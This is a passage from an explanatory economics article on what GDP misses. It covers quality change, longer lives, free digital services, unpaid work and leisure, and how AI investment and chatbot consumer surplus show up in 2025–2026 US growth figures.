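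If the range is right, official figures overstate the growth of real consumption by 0.3 to 1.0 percentage points a year. Accumulated from 1959, that error would make consumption in 2019 between 16% and 45% lower than those figures imply. The Sears study suggests the opposite, but it covers only goods and ends in 1990. The two periods overlap by about 30 years, and the gap in the Sears study is largest before 1959. Both could be partly right, and there is no good basis for applying a fixed correction to all official growth rates.

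### Can missed quality explain the slowdown after 2004?

US labour productivity growth fell by more than half after 2004, just as smartphones and online services were spreading. Syverson (2016), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the U.S. Productivity Slowdown*, gives these averages:

| Period | 1947–1973 | 1974–1994 | 1995–2004 | 2005–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity growth per year | 2.7% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 1.3% |

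Missed benefits from new technology can help explain the growth slowdown only if statisticians missed more of them after 2004 than before. Suppose they understated growth by one point every year. True growth was then 3.8% in 1995–2004 and 2.3% in 2005–2015, which is still a fall of 1.5 points. To explain the whole slowdown, the error would have to have grown by 1.5 points between the two periods.

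Byrne, Fernald and Reinsdorf (2016), in *Does the United States Have a Productivity Slowdown or a Measurement Problem?*, found little evidence that measurement errors explain the slowdown. Official figures missed improvements in computers and related equipment, and for some products the problem got worse. But the figures had also missed a great deal before 2004, when the United States made more of this equipment itself.

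Domestic production matters because GDP subtracts imports. If an imported phone is better than the statistics show, they understate real consumption and real imports by the same amount, so GDP is unaffected. Suppose the official figures understate growth in real computer output by 10 points a year in both periods, and American-made computers fall from 2% of US output in the first to 0.5% in the second. Correcting the error adds 0.2 points to growth in the first period but only 0.05 in the second, so a measured slowdown of 1.5 points becomes 1.65. The actual corrections by Byrne and colleagues also made the slowdown in labour productivity larger.

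Syverson (2017), in *Challenges to Mismeasurement Explanations for the US Productivity Slowdown*, found productivity slowdowns in dozens of countries, but their size was unrelated to how important digital technology was in each country. If statisticians were missing the gains from that technology, measured productivity growth should have slowed most in countries that made or used a lot of it.

He also compared the supposed hidden gains with the output lost to the slowdown. In 2016, he estimated that US GDP would have been about $3 trillion higher, or $9,200 per person, if productivity growth had continued at its earlier pace. A relatively optimistic estimate of the benefits of internet technologies, including free services that GDP largely leaves out by design, is about $1 trillion in 2015, according to an American Economic Association summary. Most other estimates are far smaller.

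These tests concern digital technology, so the error could still be growing elsewhere, such as in medicine. But they show that fast progress in a visible technology does not by itself mean the statistics have become less accurate.

The same reasoning applies to AI. If statisticians always miss one percentage point of growth, a true acceleration from 3% to 10% will appear as one from 2% to 9%, which would still be obvious. To keep measured growth at 2%, the error would have to rise from one point to eight. An eight-point error is more than five times the gap in the Sears study, and it would have to extend across the whole economy, including the many services that Sears never sold through its catalogues.

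## Which gains, such as longer lives and free services, does GDP leave out?

Even a perfect price index would cover only the things people buy. A mother whose children all survive and a worker who gets home an hour earlier are better off, but neither gain counts as output. Such gains could become very large without raising measured growth. Medicine is the main historical case, since it has already added decades to most people's lives.

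### Twenty more years of life

Acemoglu and Johnson (2007), in *Disease and Development*, studied an unprecedented improvement in the health of poor countries that began in the 1940s. Until then, doctors had few effective drugs against the deadliest diseases there, and other measures, such as draining swamps, were expensive. Penicillin, which cures many bacterial infections, became widely available by the early 1950s. Streptomycin, discovered in 1944, worked against tuberculosis, then the world's deadliest disease. A vaccine against yellow fever came into wide use, and health workers sprayed houses with DDT, a cheap insecticide that kills the mosquitoes that spread malaria.

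Richer countries had made much of their progress earlier, partly through sanitation. Acemoglu and Johnson cite an estimate that clean water accounted for about half of the fall in American mortality in the early twentieth century.

| Countries, by income in 1940 | Life expectancy, 1940 | Life expectancy, 1980 | GDP per person in 1980 (1940 = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | 65 | 74 | 2.6 |
| Middle-income | 51 | 70 | 2.8 |
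| Poor | 41 | 62 | 2.3 |

Poor countries halved their gap with rich countries in life expectancy but did not narrow the gap in income. Life expectancy can also differ widely at the same income. India in the late 1990s had about the same income per person as Britain in 1820, but its life expectancy was 60, compared with 40 in Britain.

These averages do not show how better health affected incomes, because poor countries differed from rich ones in many other ways. Acemoglu and Johnson therefore looked for improvements in health that did not depend on a country's own economy. For 47 countries, none of them in Africa, they added up the death rates from 15 infectious diseases in about 1940. They then set the rate for each disease to zero from the decade when an effective way to treat or prevent it became available worldwide.

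If tuberculosis killed 3 in every 1,000 people a year in a country and malaria killed 2, "predicted mortality" there would fall by 5 per 1,000 in the 1940s, regardless of how well the government ran its clinics. A country where these diseases had killed fewer people had less to gain from the same discoveries. Predicted mortality was closely related to gains in life expectancy after 1940 but not before, as one would expect if the discoveries caused those gains.

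Acemoglu and Johnson found that where life expectancy rose by 1% for this reason, population rose by 1.7% to 2% over the next 40 to 60 years. On their estimate, an increase in life expectancy from 41 to 62 years would at least double the population. Total GDP rose by much less than population, and they found no sign that GDP per person rose. More people had to share the same land and, at first, the same machines, as in the village where a better crop let more children survive.

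Bloom, Canning and Fink (2013), in *Disease and Development Revisited*, objected that Acemoglu and Johnson's study left out each country's initial health. Countries with the lowest life expectancy in 1940 gained the most afterwards (the correlation between starting level and later gain was −0.97). Poor health in 1940 may itself have slowed later growth, for example because sickly children became less productive adults. If so, Acemoglu and Johnson attributed slower growth to better health when earlier disease had caused it.

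When Bloom and colleagues added life expectancy in 1940 to a simple regression, improvements in health were associated with faster growth instead of slower. They did not claim to have measured the true effect of health on growth. After they accounted for starting life expectancy, predicted mortality was almost unrelated to which countries' health improved, so economists could no longer use it to test whether better health caused the change in growth.

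In their 2014 reply, also titled *Disease and Development*, Acemoglu and Johnson controlled for life expectancy in 1900 instead of 1940. In one version, the estimated effect for 1940–80 shrank almost to zero, while the effect for 1940–2000 stayed negative. None of their further tests found a positive effect. They also cited evidence from studies of individuals suggesting that raising life expectancy from 40 to 60 would eventually raise GDP per person by 15%, or by 25% on the most favourable assumptions.

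Whether the effect was positive or negative is still disputed, partly because a sample of 47 countries is too small to settle it. But even a 25% gain over 40 years would add less than 0.6 percentage points a year to growth, in a period when life expectancy in poor countries rose by half.

Dividing GDP by population also hides some of the benefit of saving lives. The economist Alwyn Young, cited by Acemoglu and Johnson, calculated that the HIV/AIDS epidemic in Africa might raise income per person, because the survivors would have more land and capital each. In *Population and Welfare* (2024), Adhami, Bils and colleagues measure welfare by both the number of people and what each consumes. They estimate that since 1960, a 1% increase in population has typically added as much to welfare as a nearly 3% increase in consumption per person. Their estimate depends on the ethical view that more people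 living good lives makes the world better, which not everyone accepts.

### What were the extra years worth?

As with the $10 pill, GDP counts medical care at what it costs, so economists have to value the extra years separately, usually by estimating what people will pay for a small reduction in their risk of death. *Measuring human welfare in the Age of AI*, from Faster, Please!, gives an example. Suppose workers want an extra $1,000 a year to take a job that kills one more worker in every 10,000 each year. Together, 10,000 of them would accept $10 million for one additional expected death, and that amount is called the value of a statistical life (VSL). It measures how people trade money against small risks, not the price at which anyone would agree to die.

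The economists Kevin Murphy and Robert Topel used willingness to pay to value American gains in longevity. NBER's *The Value of Health and Longevity*, a summary of their work, puts the gains over the twentieth century at about $1.3 million per person, and those made between 1970 and 2000 at about $3.2 trillion a year. Chicago Booth's *The Value of Life* equates the latter figure to half of average annual GDP over the period. To judge whether such sums are reasonable, Topel suggests asking whether you would take $1.2 million to have the health of an average American in 1900, when life expectancy was 30 years shorter. Anyone who would refuse should think the estimate is too low.

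Theresa Kreif of the University of Hawaii describes a similar thought experiment by William Nordhaus, in which you choose between today's health with the goods of the 1950s and today's goods with the health of the 1950s, which means 11 fewer years of life on average. If you find the choice difficult, you value half a century of better health about as much as half a century of better goods. *The Value of Life in General Equilibrium*, by Jena, Mulligan and colleagues, reports that recent estimates also found the gain in longevity over a full century to be worth about as much as the growth in income per person.

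Counting longer lives would raise measured growth substantially, but not to explosive rates. If income rises sevenfold in a century, and longer lives are worth as much as that increase, the total gain is equivalent to a thirteenfold rise in income. Annual growth would be 2.6% instead of 2%.

The correction can also vary over time. Murphy and Topel found that counting new "health capital" would raise output per person by 10% to 50%, depending on the period. A constant 50% addition would raise the level of output but not its growth rate. If the addition rose from 10% to 50% over 30 years, it would add about one percentage point a year to growth.

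### The price of giving up Facebook

GDP leaves out much of the value of free digital services because people don't pay to use them. Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, estimated this value by asking how much money people would accept to go without the services.

In one experiment, economists offered American Facebook users between $1 and $1,000 to stay off the site for a month. Each person saw a single offer and could only accept or refuse it. To encourage honest answers, the economists acted on the choice of one respondent in every 200, and paid only after checking that the person had stayed off Facebook. The median user wanted about $48 in 2016 and $38 in 2017, though the margins of error are wide enough that the drop could be chance.

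They ran similar experiments with students in a European laboratory. The median student wanted €536 to give up WhatsApp for a month, €97 for Facebook and nothing for Twitter. Students said they used WhatsApp to organise their daily lives with friends and family. A student who quits alone loses touch with the group, but if WhatsApp disappeared, the whole group could move to another app. Adding up individual answers may therefore overstate the total loss.

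GDP partly counts free services that are funded by advertising. A reader of City Journal pointed out that Facebook earns money from advertising, as television stations have for decades. Advertising is an intermediate good, so it enters GDP through the price of whatever the advertiser sells. But advertising revenue need not rise with the benefit to users, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues note that WhatsApp and Wikipedia had none. When people read Wikipedia instead of buying encyclopedias, recorded spending falls even though they have more to read.

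The largest values in the study come from a survey with 64,940 responses, in which nobody actually had to give anything up. It asked what people would accept to lose a whole category of services, such as every search engine, for a year. A separate exercise asked people to pick the best and worst from lists of possible losses, some of which were cuts in income. The two methods gave very different amounts:

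| Loss for one year | Median payment people would accept, 2017 | How bad the loss seemed beside a cut in income |
|---|---|---|
| All search engines | $17,530 | Between $500 and $1,000 |
| All email | $8,414 | Between $500 and $1,000 |
| Online maps | $3,648 | Between $10 and $100 |
| Video streaming | $1,173 | Between $10 and $100 |
| Online shopping | $842 | Between $100 and $500 |

Brynjolfsson and colleagues stress that the methods rank services similarly (correlation 0.91). But a comparison with GDP depends more on the dollar amounts, which differ by a factor of at least 17 for search engines. People usually demand more to give something up than they would pay to get it, and the ranking exercise is closer to asking what they would pay. Even so, people ranked losing the entire internet as less bad than losing $5,000 of income, while the values for the categories in the first survey add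 up to about $32,000.

Some of that $32,000 is already in GDP. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that people set such a high price on search engines and email partly because they need them for work. GDP already counts the output of that work, so adding the full value of the tools would count part of it twice.

The economists accept that people may exaggerate when no money is at stake, but argue that changes from year to year are still informative if people exaggerate equally each time. Their own figures make this hard to rely on. The total for all eight categories in the survey rose by about $6,600 between 2016 and 2017, roughly a tenth of US GDP per person. Email, maps and the other services are unlikely to have improved that much in a year. For most categories, the margins of error for the two years overlap.

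With two other economists, the same team proposed GDP-B (B for benefits), which adds to ordinary GDP the value people get from new and free goods. Suppose a free service spreads from nobody to 60% of the population over 13 years in a country with a GDP of $60,000 per person. If each user would want $500 a year to give it up, roughly what the Facebook experiments imply, the service ends up worth $300 a year per resident. That is 0.5% of GDP, or about 0.04 percentage points of extra growth a year. Adding a full percentage point to annual growth would take about 26 such services over the same 13 years.

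GDP-B could show much faster growth than GDP if search engines really are worth $17,530 a year and that value appeared within a decade or two. Economists therefore need to know how large these values are, but so far they have established little more than their ranking.

### Work at home and time off

GDP also leaves out unpaid work in the home. In a well-known example that City Journal repeats, GDP falls when a man marries his maid and she keeps doing the same work without pay.

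Technology can cause the same change on a larger scale. Suppose a family pays a laundry $1,500 a year, then buys a washing machine for $600 that lasts ten years. Over the decade, recorded spending on clean clothes falls from $15,000 to $600 plus the cost of water, soap and electricity. GDP recovers if the laundry workers find other jobs of equal value, but it still leaves out the washing the family now does at home. If AI let people draft their own contracts and teach their own children, more work would move out of the market.

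Work can also move from the home to the market, which makes growth look too fast. If two neighbours who each look after their own child instead paid each other $20,000 a year to look after the other's, GDP would rise by $40,000, although the children would receive no more care than before. When parents take paid jobs and buy childcare and ready-made meals, GDP counts both their new output and what they buy, but does not subtract the work they used to do at home.

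GDP also leaves out leisure. If output per hour grows by 1% a year for 50 years and workers take the whole gain as time off, a 40-hour week shrinks to about 24 hours while GDP stays the same. Labour productivity figures would capture this gain, but not time saved on housework. A robot that cost $2,000 a year and saved a family 20 hours of chores a week would add at most $2,000 a year to GDP. If the family valued its time at $15 an hour, the time saved would be worth $15,600 a year.

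Chad Jones and the economist Peter Klenow built a measure of living standards that includes leisure, life expectancy and inequality as well as consumption. In 2005 French GDP per person was about two-thirds of the American level. According to Equitable Growth's *Looking beyond GDP when measuring welfare*, France reached about 92% on the broader measure, with more leisure, lower mortality and less inequality contributing equally to the difference. Poorer countries were even further behind rich ones on this measure than on GDP, because their people die younger and their incomes are more unequal.

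### Living standards without a price index

Every method so far values one benefit at a time and adds it to GDP. Trammell and Jones (2026), in *When GDP Misleads*, instead infer how good people's lives are from what they will pay to stay alive. The paper opens with Nathan Rothschild, the richest man of the 1830s. He died in 1836 of an infection that $10 of antibiotics could probably cure today, but more of the goods available then would not have saved him.

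Lifetime utility is how much better a person judges the rest of their life to be than death. Suppose someone's remaining life is worth 100 units of utility and an extra dollar is worth 0.00001 units. This person would trade money for small risks of death at a rate of $10 million per life. This rate is the value of a statistical life (VSL), which equals lifetime utility divided by the utility of an extra dollar.

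A rising VSL can therefore mean that life has improved, or only that people have become rich enough not to miss a dollar. Trammell and Jones use interest rates to tell these apart. Someone who saves $100 at 5% interest gives up $100 of spending now for $105 next year. Suppose this person also counts next year's wellbeing for 1% less, simply because it comes later. If they are content with how much they save, they must expect an extra dollar to be worth about 4% less to them next year. If the VSL rises by 6% over that year, lifetime utility has risen by about 2%. As a formula:

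growth of lifetime utility = growth of VSL + discount rate − interest rate

The discount rate is the 1% by which people count later wellbeing for less.

The method needs no deflator because inflation cancels out. If inflation is three points higher and nothing else changes, the VSL in dollars grows three points faster and lenders demand three points more interest. The method also doesn't require anyone to decide how much better a phone is than a telegram. Trammell explains in *Utility Growth and the VSL* that the formula holds regardless of how products, tastes, health or leisure change.

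For the VSL, Trammell and Jones use estimates that the economists Dora Costa and Matthew Kahn made from census data on young American men between 1940 and 1980. They link these to the US Department of Transportation's figure of $13.7 million for 2024. With a discount rate of 1%, this gives the following results, in % per year:

| Period | Growth of VSL | Interest rate | Growth of lifetime utility |
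|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–1950 | 10.6 | 1.5 | 10.1 |
| 1950–1960 | 3.2 | 3.1 | 1.1 |
| 1960–1970 | 11.5 | 5.2 | 7.4 |
| 1970–1980 | 9.6 | 7.5 | 3.0 |
| 1980–2024 | 3.4 | 4.9 | −0.5 |
| 1940–2024 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 2.3 |

Growth of 2.3% a year over 84 years makes lifetime utility about seven times as high. If the value of a statistical life instead grew in line with income, the increase would be about fivefold.

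Conventional methods give only about a doubling. They assume a fixed relationship between consumption and utility, in which each extra dollar matters less than the one before. In one version that Trammell uses, utility is the logarithm of annual consumption divided by $1,000. A rise in consumption from $10,000 to $50,000 then increases utility by only 70%. Even if 25 years of explosive growth then made consumption about 700 times larger, utility would not triple. Trammell and Jones think new goods explain the difference, because people can buy worthwhile things that did not exist before.

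Their result depends heavily on the interest rate. They start from the rate on Treasury bills, which are short-term loans to the US government. Investors accept unusually low interest on these because they are safe and easy to sell, so Trammell and Jones add one percentage point. A different addition changes the result drastically, as their figures for the version with a fivefold rise show:

| Interest rate used | Lifetime utility in 2024 (1940 = 1) |
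|---|---|
| Treasury bill rate | 11.9 |
| 1 point higher | 5.1 |
| 2 points higher | 2.2 |
| 3 points higher | 1.0 |
| 4 points higher | 0.4 |

Lowering annual growth by two percentage points gives a result close to the conventional one. Lowering it by four implies that Americans' lifetime utility has fallen by more than half since 1940. Each point has such a large effect because it compounds over 84 years.

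The evidence for 1940–80 is less fragile. Trammell assumed that safe investments had paid about 7% a year and that people had not discounted the future at all, both of which lower the estimate. Even with these assumptions, lifetime utility rose by 61% over those 40 years, compared with 46% by the conventional method.

A bigger problem is that these figures show lifetime utility falling by about a fifth since 1980, while personal computers, the internet and smartphones spread. They also show it more than doubling in the 1940s and then hardly growing in the 1950s. These swings probably come more from errors in the VSL than from changes in how good life was. Trammell doubts that much can be learned from linking Costa and Kahn's series, which covers only young men, to a government figure that covers everyone and uses a different method.

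Even an accurate VSL could rise for reasons other than better lives. Trammell suggests that people may fear death more than they used to because fewer of them believe in heaven. Workers may also have learned how dangerous some jobs are. If miners once underestimated the risk of mining, they would have accepted too little extra pay for it, and the VSL would have risen as they learned the true risk. Trammell takes the finding as weak evidence for each of these explanations and for faster growth in utility.

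### Harms that nobody pays for

The Cato Institute uses Trammell and Jones's result to argue that if GDP misleads, it understates progress. It also notes that countries with higher GDP per person tend to have longer lives, fewer infant deaths and more satisfied citizens. These correlations are good evidence against dismissing GDP, but they are little help in judging whether it understates or overstates progress from a new technology, because GDP leaves out harms as well as benefits.

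Pollution is the usual example of a harm that GDP leaves out, and the American Economic Association mentions it in describing Jones and Klenow's work. Suppose new factories raise output by 2%, or $20 billion, in a country with 50 million people and a GDP of $1 trillion. Their smoke raises everyone's risk of dying each year by 1 in 10,000, so 5,000 more people die. If the value of a statistical life (VSL) is $4 million, these deaths are valued at $20 billion, which cancels the whole gain. GDP still grows by 2%, and by slightly more if hospitals hire extra staff to treat the sick.

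Free services can also do unpriced harm. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention false news that users spread, and damage to users' health that they do not fully recognise. The amount a person would accept to give up Facebook includes neither harm. It may even be higher for someone who finds the site hard to stop using.

In principle, the value of a statistical life (VSL) method counts harms along with benefits, since people will pay less to prolong a life that crime or dirty air has made worse. But it covers only effects that people know about and that matter to their own lives. Smoke that drifts from a factory to another town does not lower the factory owner's VSL, and a danger that nobody has noticed does not affect wages.

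## Is AI already doing more than GDP shows?

AI has advanced quickly enough since 2023 to test these ideas against current figures. US real GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, up from 2.2% in the second, according to BEA's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is what growth would be if one quarter's pace lasted a whole year, so it swings widely. The rate was only 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, according to *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026).

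Productivity growth over a full year is a steadier guide. Output per hour outside farming rose by 2.4% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% between 2007 and 2019 and an average of 2.2% since 1947. American productivity growth has recovered from a slow period to about its long-run average.

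Economists disagree about whether AI has contributed to the recent pickup in productivity. In March 2026, Imas saw signs of gains from AI in newly revised data and reported that the Harvard economist Jason Furman did too (*What is the impact of AI on productivity?*). By November, Furman called such signs "debatable and not large" (*The AI Boom's Two Engines*). Carollo, Crane and two other Federal Reserve economists are more doubtful. They conclude in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI has had little effect on national productivity so far, and that the pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI.

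### Where the spending goes

AI's effect on investment is much easier to see. Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Alphabet together invested about $97 billion in 2020 and more than $400 billion in 2025. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports projections of over $800 billion for 2026. Furman puts current US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP.

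Much of this money pays for goods made abroad. Nvidia designs its AI chips in the United States, but factories in Taiwan and elsewhere make them, and firms in Asia and Mexico assemble many of the servers. Suppose a company builds a data centre for $100 million, including $75 million of imported equipment. Investment rises by $100 million, statisticians subtract the $75 million of imports, and GDP rises by $25 million. The subtraction only removes foreign production that the investment figure included, so it doesn't mean that imports make the country poorer. The $75 million adds to GDP in the countries that made the equipment.

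Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that investment in computing equipment and software added more than one percentage point to annualised US growth in the first quarter of 2025, but only about 0.3 points after subtracting technology imports. Over the first nine months of that year, the net contribution was about a fifth of GDP growth. Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026) shows that in the third quarter of 2026, imports of computers and chips subtracted about as much from growth as investment in computers and software added.

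Furman instead estimated how much smaller the economy would be without the boom. He used the Federal Reserve's main model of the US economy and counted only data-centre spending above its 2015–2022 trend. This extra spending had reached 1.3% of GDP by the third quarter of 2026, but imports accounted for about one percentage point of that. In the simulation, the boom raised GDP by about 0.3%. Because the boom began in mid-2024, this amounts to little more than 0.1 percentage points of growth a year. The rise in share prices that came with the boom also led people to spend more, and including this spending doubles the effect on GDP to 0.6%.

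These estimates may be too low. Furman warns in *What If?*, his page of simulations, that the model tends to show small responses, partly because economists fitted it to data from calmer times. Carpinelli and colleagues add that official figures may classify some AI servers as goods that firms use up in production, which would leave them out of investment. The figures may also omit part of the income that American chip designers earn from production abroad.

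But the boom draws resources away from other projects. Furman notes that private investment other than computers, communications equipment and data centres has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) cites widespread reports of businesses unable to find construction workers.

Investment figures also measure only what companies have built. A new data centre adds the same amount to GDP in the year it is built whether its chips are later used to help cure diseases or sit idle. To find out whether AI is doing more than GDP shows, economists need to estimate what the chips produce.

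### From $219 billion to growth of over 2,000%

*Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that AI computing in American data centres would have cost $90 billion to rent in 2024 and $219 billion in 2025, an increase of 142%. Korinek and McKelvey began with projections of how much electricity the data centres use for AI, worked out how many hours each type of chip could run on it, and multiplied those hours by the market price of renting the chips. The figures are therefore not records of what anyone paid, but they broadly agree with data on chip sales.

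They then asked how much more a dollar of computing could do. There is very little data on how companies divide their computing, so they assumed that half goes to answering users' requests (inference) and half to training and developing models.

The paper's price index for inference uses prices from OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to AI models. It groups models by their performance on benchmarks, which are standard tests of ability, and tracks the lowest price in each group. AI companies charge by the token, roughly a fragment of a word, and the price per token at a given level of performance fell by 97% a year, or 35-fold. But models' answers also grew longer, by a factor of about 2.2 a year. The price of an answer therefore fell about 16-fold a year (35 divided by 2.2), so an answer that cost $1 one year cost about 6 cents the next, which is the 94% annual fall in the index. A fall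 of 20% to 30% a year is exceptional for an official price index.

For training, they used research on how quickly methods improve. The computing needed to train a model to a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds a year. Computing itself also became cheaper. The table shows how these estimates combine, as multiples of the 2024 level:

| Use of computing | Spending in 2025 | Output per dollar in 2025 | Quality-adjusted output in 2025 |
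|---|---|---|---|
| Answering requests | 2.4 | 16 | 39 |
| Training and development | 2.4 | 3.7 | 8.9 |
| Both | 2.4 | – | 24 |

An increase to 24 times the earlier level is growth of about 2,300%, or 2,271% before rounding.

When prices fall this fast, the last figure depends heavily on the choice of weights. It is a simple average of 39 and 8.9, which weights the two uses by their equal shares of spending. This method uses the earlier year's prices, which favours whatever has become cheap fastest. A Fisher index of the same two numbers gives about 18.5, which is still an extraordinary rate.

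Korinek and McKelvey also estimate that measured US growth would be up to two percentage points higher in 2024 and up to four points higher in 2025 if statisticians counted the improvement in AI. They present these figures as upper bounds, which would apply only if the whole improvement passed directly into final output.

### How less than 1% of GDP could add four points

Four points seems far too much for AI computing, which was worth roughly 0.3% of GDP in 2024 and 0.7% in 2025. Suppose all of it was final output, its quantity rose 20-fold, and the output of everything else stayed the same.

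At 2024 prices, AI starts with 0.3% of GDP and grows by 1,900%, so it adds 0.3% × 19, or 5.7%. At 2025 prices, AI makes up 0.7% of GDP in 2025, and a twentieth as much AI would have been worth only 0.035%. The 2024 economy would therefore have been 0.665% smaller than the 2025 one, which means growth of about 0.7%. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two results:

| Weights | AI's contribution to real GDP growth |
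|---|---|
| 2024 prices | 5.7 points |
| 2025 prices | 0.7 points |
| Fisher index | 3.2 points |

With a 24-fold increase instead of 20-fold, the Fisher result is about 3.7 points, close to Korinek and McKelvey's upper bound. The increase in spending would add about 0.4 of those points even if prices had not fallen, and the rest comes from the price index.

AI's price fell steeply, but people and companies bought so much more of it that its share of GDP more than doubled in a year, unlike the drug that becomes almost free and shrinks as a share of spending. If AI's share kept growing, chain-weighting would give it more weight every year. The upper bound is therefore consistent with the way BEA calculates growth. Its weakness is that it assumes all AI output is final and each improvement is worth as much as the price index implies.

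### AI as an input

Firms use much of what AI produces to make other goods and services. Suppose an accounting firm pays $1,000 a year for AI and sells $100,000 of tax returns. The AI then becomes 20 times better for the same price. If the firm prepares the same returns as before, real GDP doesn't change, because nobody outside the firm has received anything more. If its staff can now complete 5% more returns, real GDP rises by $5,000, and ordinary statistics on tax returns will show the increase even if statisticians don't know about the AI.

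GDP can therefore still be correct when statisticians miss an improvement in an input. They understate the AI company's real output, but they also understate the accounting firm's real purchases, and the errors cancel when they add up the two firms' value added. They would, however, attribute productivity gains that came from the AI company to the accounting firm. Total GDP would be wrong only if the final product improved in a way that the statistics miss, for instance if the tax returns contained fewer mistakes.

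Nobody knows how much AI output goes to final users. Korinek and McKelvey write that most AI production counts as intermediate in the standard accounts. Carpinelli and colleagues think final users currently buy a large share, because few ordinary businesses have built AI into their work, but they have no data on the split either. They classify a personal ChatGPT subscription as consumption, a foreign company's use of an American data centre as an export, and computing that an AI laboratory rents to train a model as investment in research. But they count a car maker's use of AI on its production line as an intermediate input.

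The other assumption is that benchmark scores measure economic value. Someone who pays $20 a month for a chatbot and asks for the same recipes and holiday plans each year does not get 16 times as much value when those answers become 16 times cheaper to produce. The price index would be right for a customer who wanted 16 times as many answers of last year's quality. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that the link between benchmarks and usefulness is uncertain, and that people often use powerful models for simple tasks.

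The price of computing power has also stopped falling in some official figures. Baker reports that prices for computers and related equipment rose at an annual rate of 13.1% in the third quarter of 2026 because of demand for chips. Answers can still get cheaper, since better methods can get more of them from an expensive chip. But Korinek and McKelvey note that more expensive computing may slow the fall in the price of answers from now on.

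### An island of machines

Korinek and McKelvey also propose a separate measure, "AI GDP". They imagine moving every data centre and AI laboratory to an island and calculating its GDP as if it were a country. The island sells AI services to everyone else and invests in new models. It imports electricity and human labour. Its new chips count as both investment and imports, so they add nothing to its GDP.

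In 2025 the island would have produced $110 billion of model training and $164 billion of AI services. Subtracting $23 billion for electricity and labour gives a GDP of about $250 billion, similar to the revenue of US passenger airlines. Most of these inputs are rough assumptions. For example, the $164 billion is the estimated cost of computing for inference plus a 50% mark-up.

Adjusted for quality, AI GDP grew by more than 2,600% in 2025. At 2023 prices it reached $31 trillion, nearly as much as the entire US economy produces in a year, but nobody would have bought that much AI at those prices. Chain-weighting cannot prevent such a large figure, because in an index that contains only AI, nearly all the weight stays on AI.

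AI GDP is more useful for tracking how quickly capacity is growing than for measuring what people gain from it. Korinek and McKelvey intend it to supplement ordinary GDP. In a policy brief, *Where is AI in GDP statistics?* (2026), they urge statistical agencies to start work on satellite accounts, extra tables that describe one part of the economy in more detail without changing the main figures.

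### What chatbots are worth to their users

Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, measured the consumer surplus from chatbots with the kind of choice experiment economists used for Facebook. They asked Americans how much they would accept to give up tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for a month. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* explains that someone who gives up a paid service also saves the subscription fee, so the answer measures only what the service is worth beyond its price.

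| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment people would accept per month | $98 | $124.50 |
| Median payment | $3.40 | $11.40 |
| Adult users | 98 million | 115 million |
| Total consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The last row is the average payment times the number of users times 12. *What is Generative AI Worth?* gives this as the total for the United States, and it far exceeds what users pay. In an article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025), two of the economists estimated a surplus of $97 billion for 2024, compared with about $7 billion in American revenue from generative AI at OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google.

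The $172 billion surplus is still small relative to the whole economy, equivalent to about 0.5% of GDP. It grew by $56 billion in eight months, a pace that would add roughly a quarter of a percentage point a year to growth if GDP included it. That is more than Furman's estimate of what the data-centre boom has added each year, but it would not make growth explosive.

The total also depends on a minority of users who value the tools very highly. The average payment in March 2026 was about 11 times the median, and the surplus would have been only $16 billion if every user had valued the tools at the median. The average is the right figure for calculating a total, but a few very high answers can change it a lot. Some people may also have set a high price because they use chatbots at work. GDP already includes what they produce there, as it does for search engines.

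### The gaps in official statistics

Coyle and Poquiz, who predicted that recorded output might fall as AI removes administrative work, also list what official statistics don't capture about AI. The most obvious omission is free use. In May 2025 OpenAI had an estimated 400 million weekly users, but only about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan.

Information about businesses is also limited. In two British surveys, about a fifth of firms said they were using or testing AI. But such surveys typically ask only whether a firm uses AI, so a company that has tried one chatbot counts the same as one that has rebuilt its business around AI. Statistics on what firms buy usually combine AI with other software, and much AI comes built into products that firms already pay for, such as office programs.

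Most of these gaps obscure where growth comes from but don't cause GDP to be understated. Coyle and Poquiz compare AI to the steam engine. Tables of what each industry bought and sold would have shown more engines and more cotton, but not that production had moved from homes to factories. Similarly, when the airline Qantas uses AI to plan routes that burn less fuel, the saving appears in productivity figures but isn't linked to AI.

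Measured growth can be too low when statisticians miss improvements in services. An AI service may improve every month at the same price, and its features change too quickly for the hedonic methods they use for cars. AI also lets companies charge each customer a different price. If an airline sets fares according to a traveller's browsing history, it is unclear which fare belongs in the price index.

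Another gap in the data is how people spend their time. AI could save people hours of paperwork at home and at work, but time-use surveys are infrequent and too coarse to show which tasks have changed. Coyle and Poquiz suggest linking more detailed surveys to production statistics, along with data from technology companies.

The 2025 edition of the international accounting rules classifies AI as a distinct type of software, which should eventually make investment in it easier to see. It also treats data as an asset, valued at the cost of producing it plus a mark-up for expected profit. Coyle and Poquiz point out that the value of training data also depends on how good the resulting AI is, so the cost of producing the data may be a poor guide to its value.

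Valuing assets at cost creates a similar problem for assets made with AI. Suppose a company used to pay an artist $50,000 for designs that it would use for years, and can now generate equally good ones for $5. If statisticians value the designs at cost, they record $5 of investment instead of $50,000, even though the company owns an equally useful asset. Real investment would stay the same only if they treated the two sets of designs as the same product at a lower price.

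### A famous problem with no buyer

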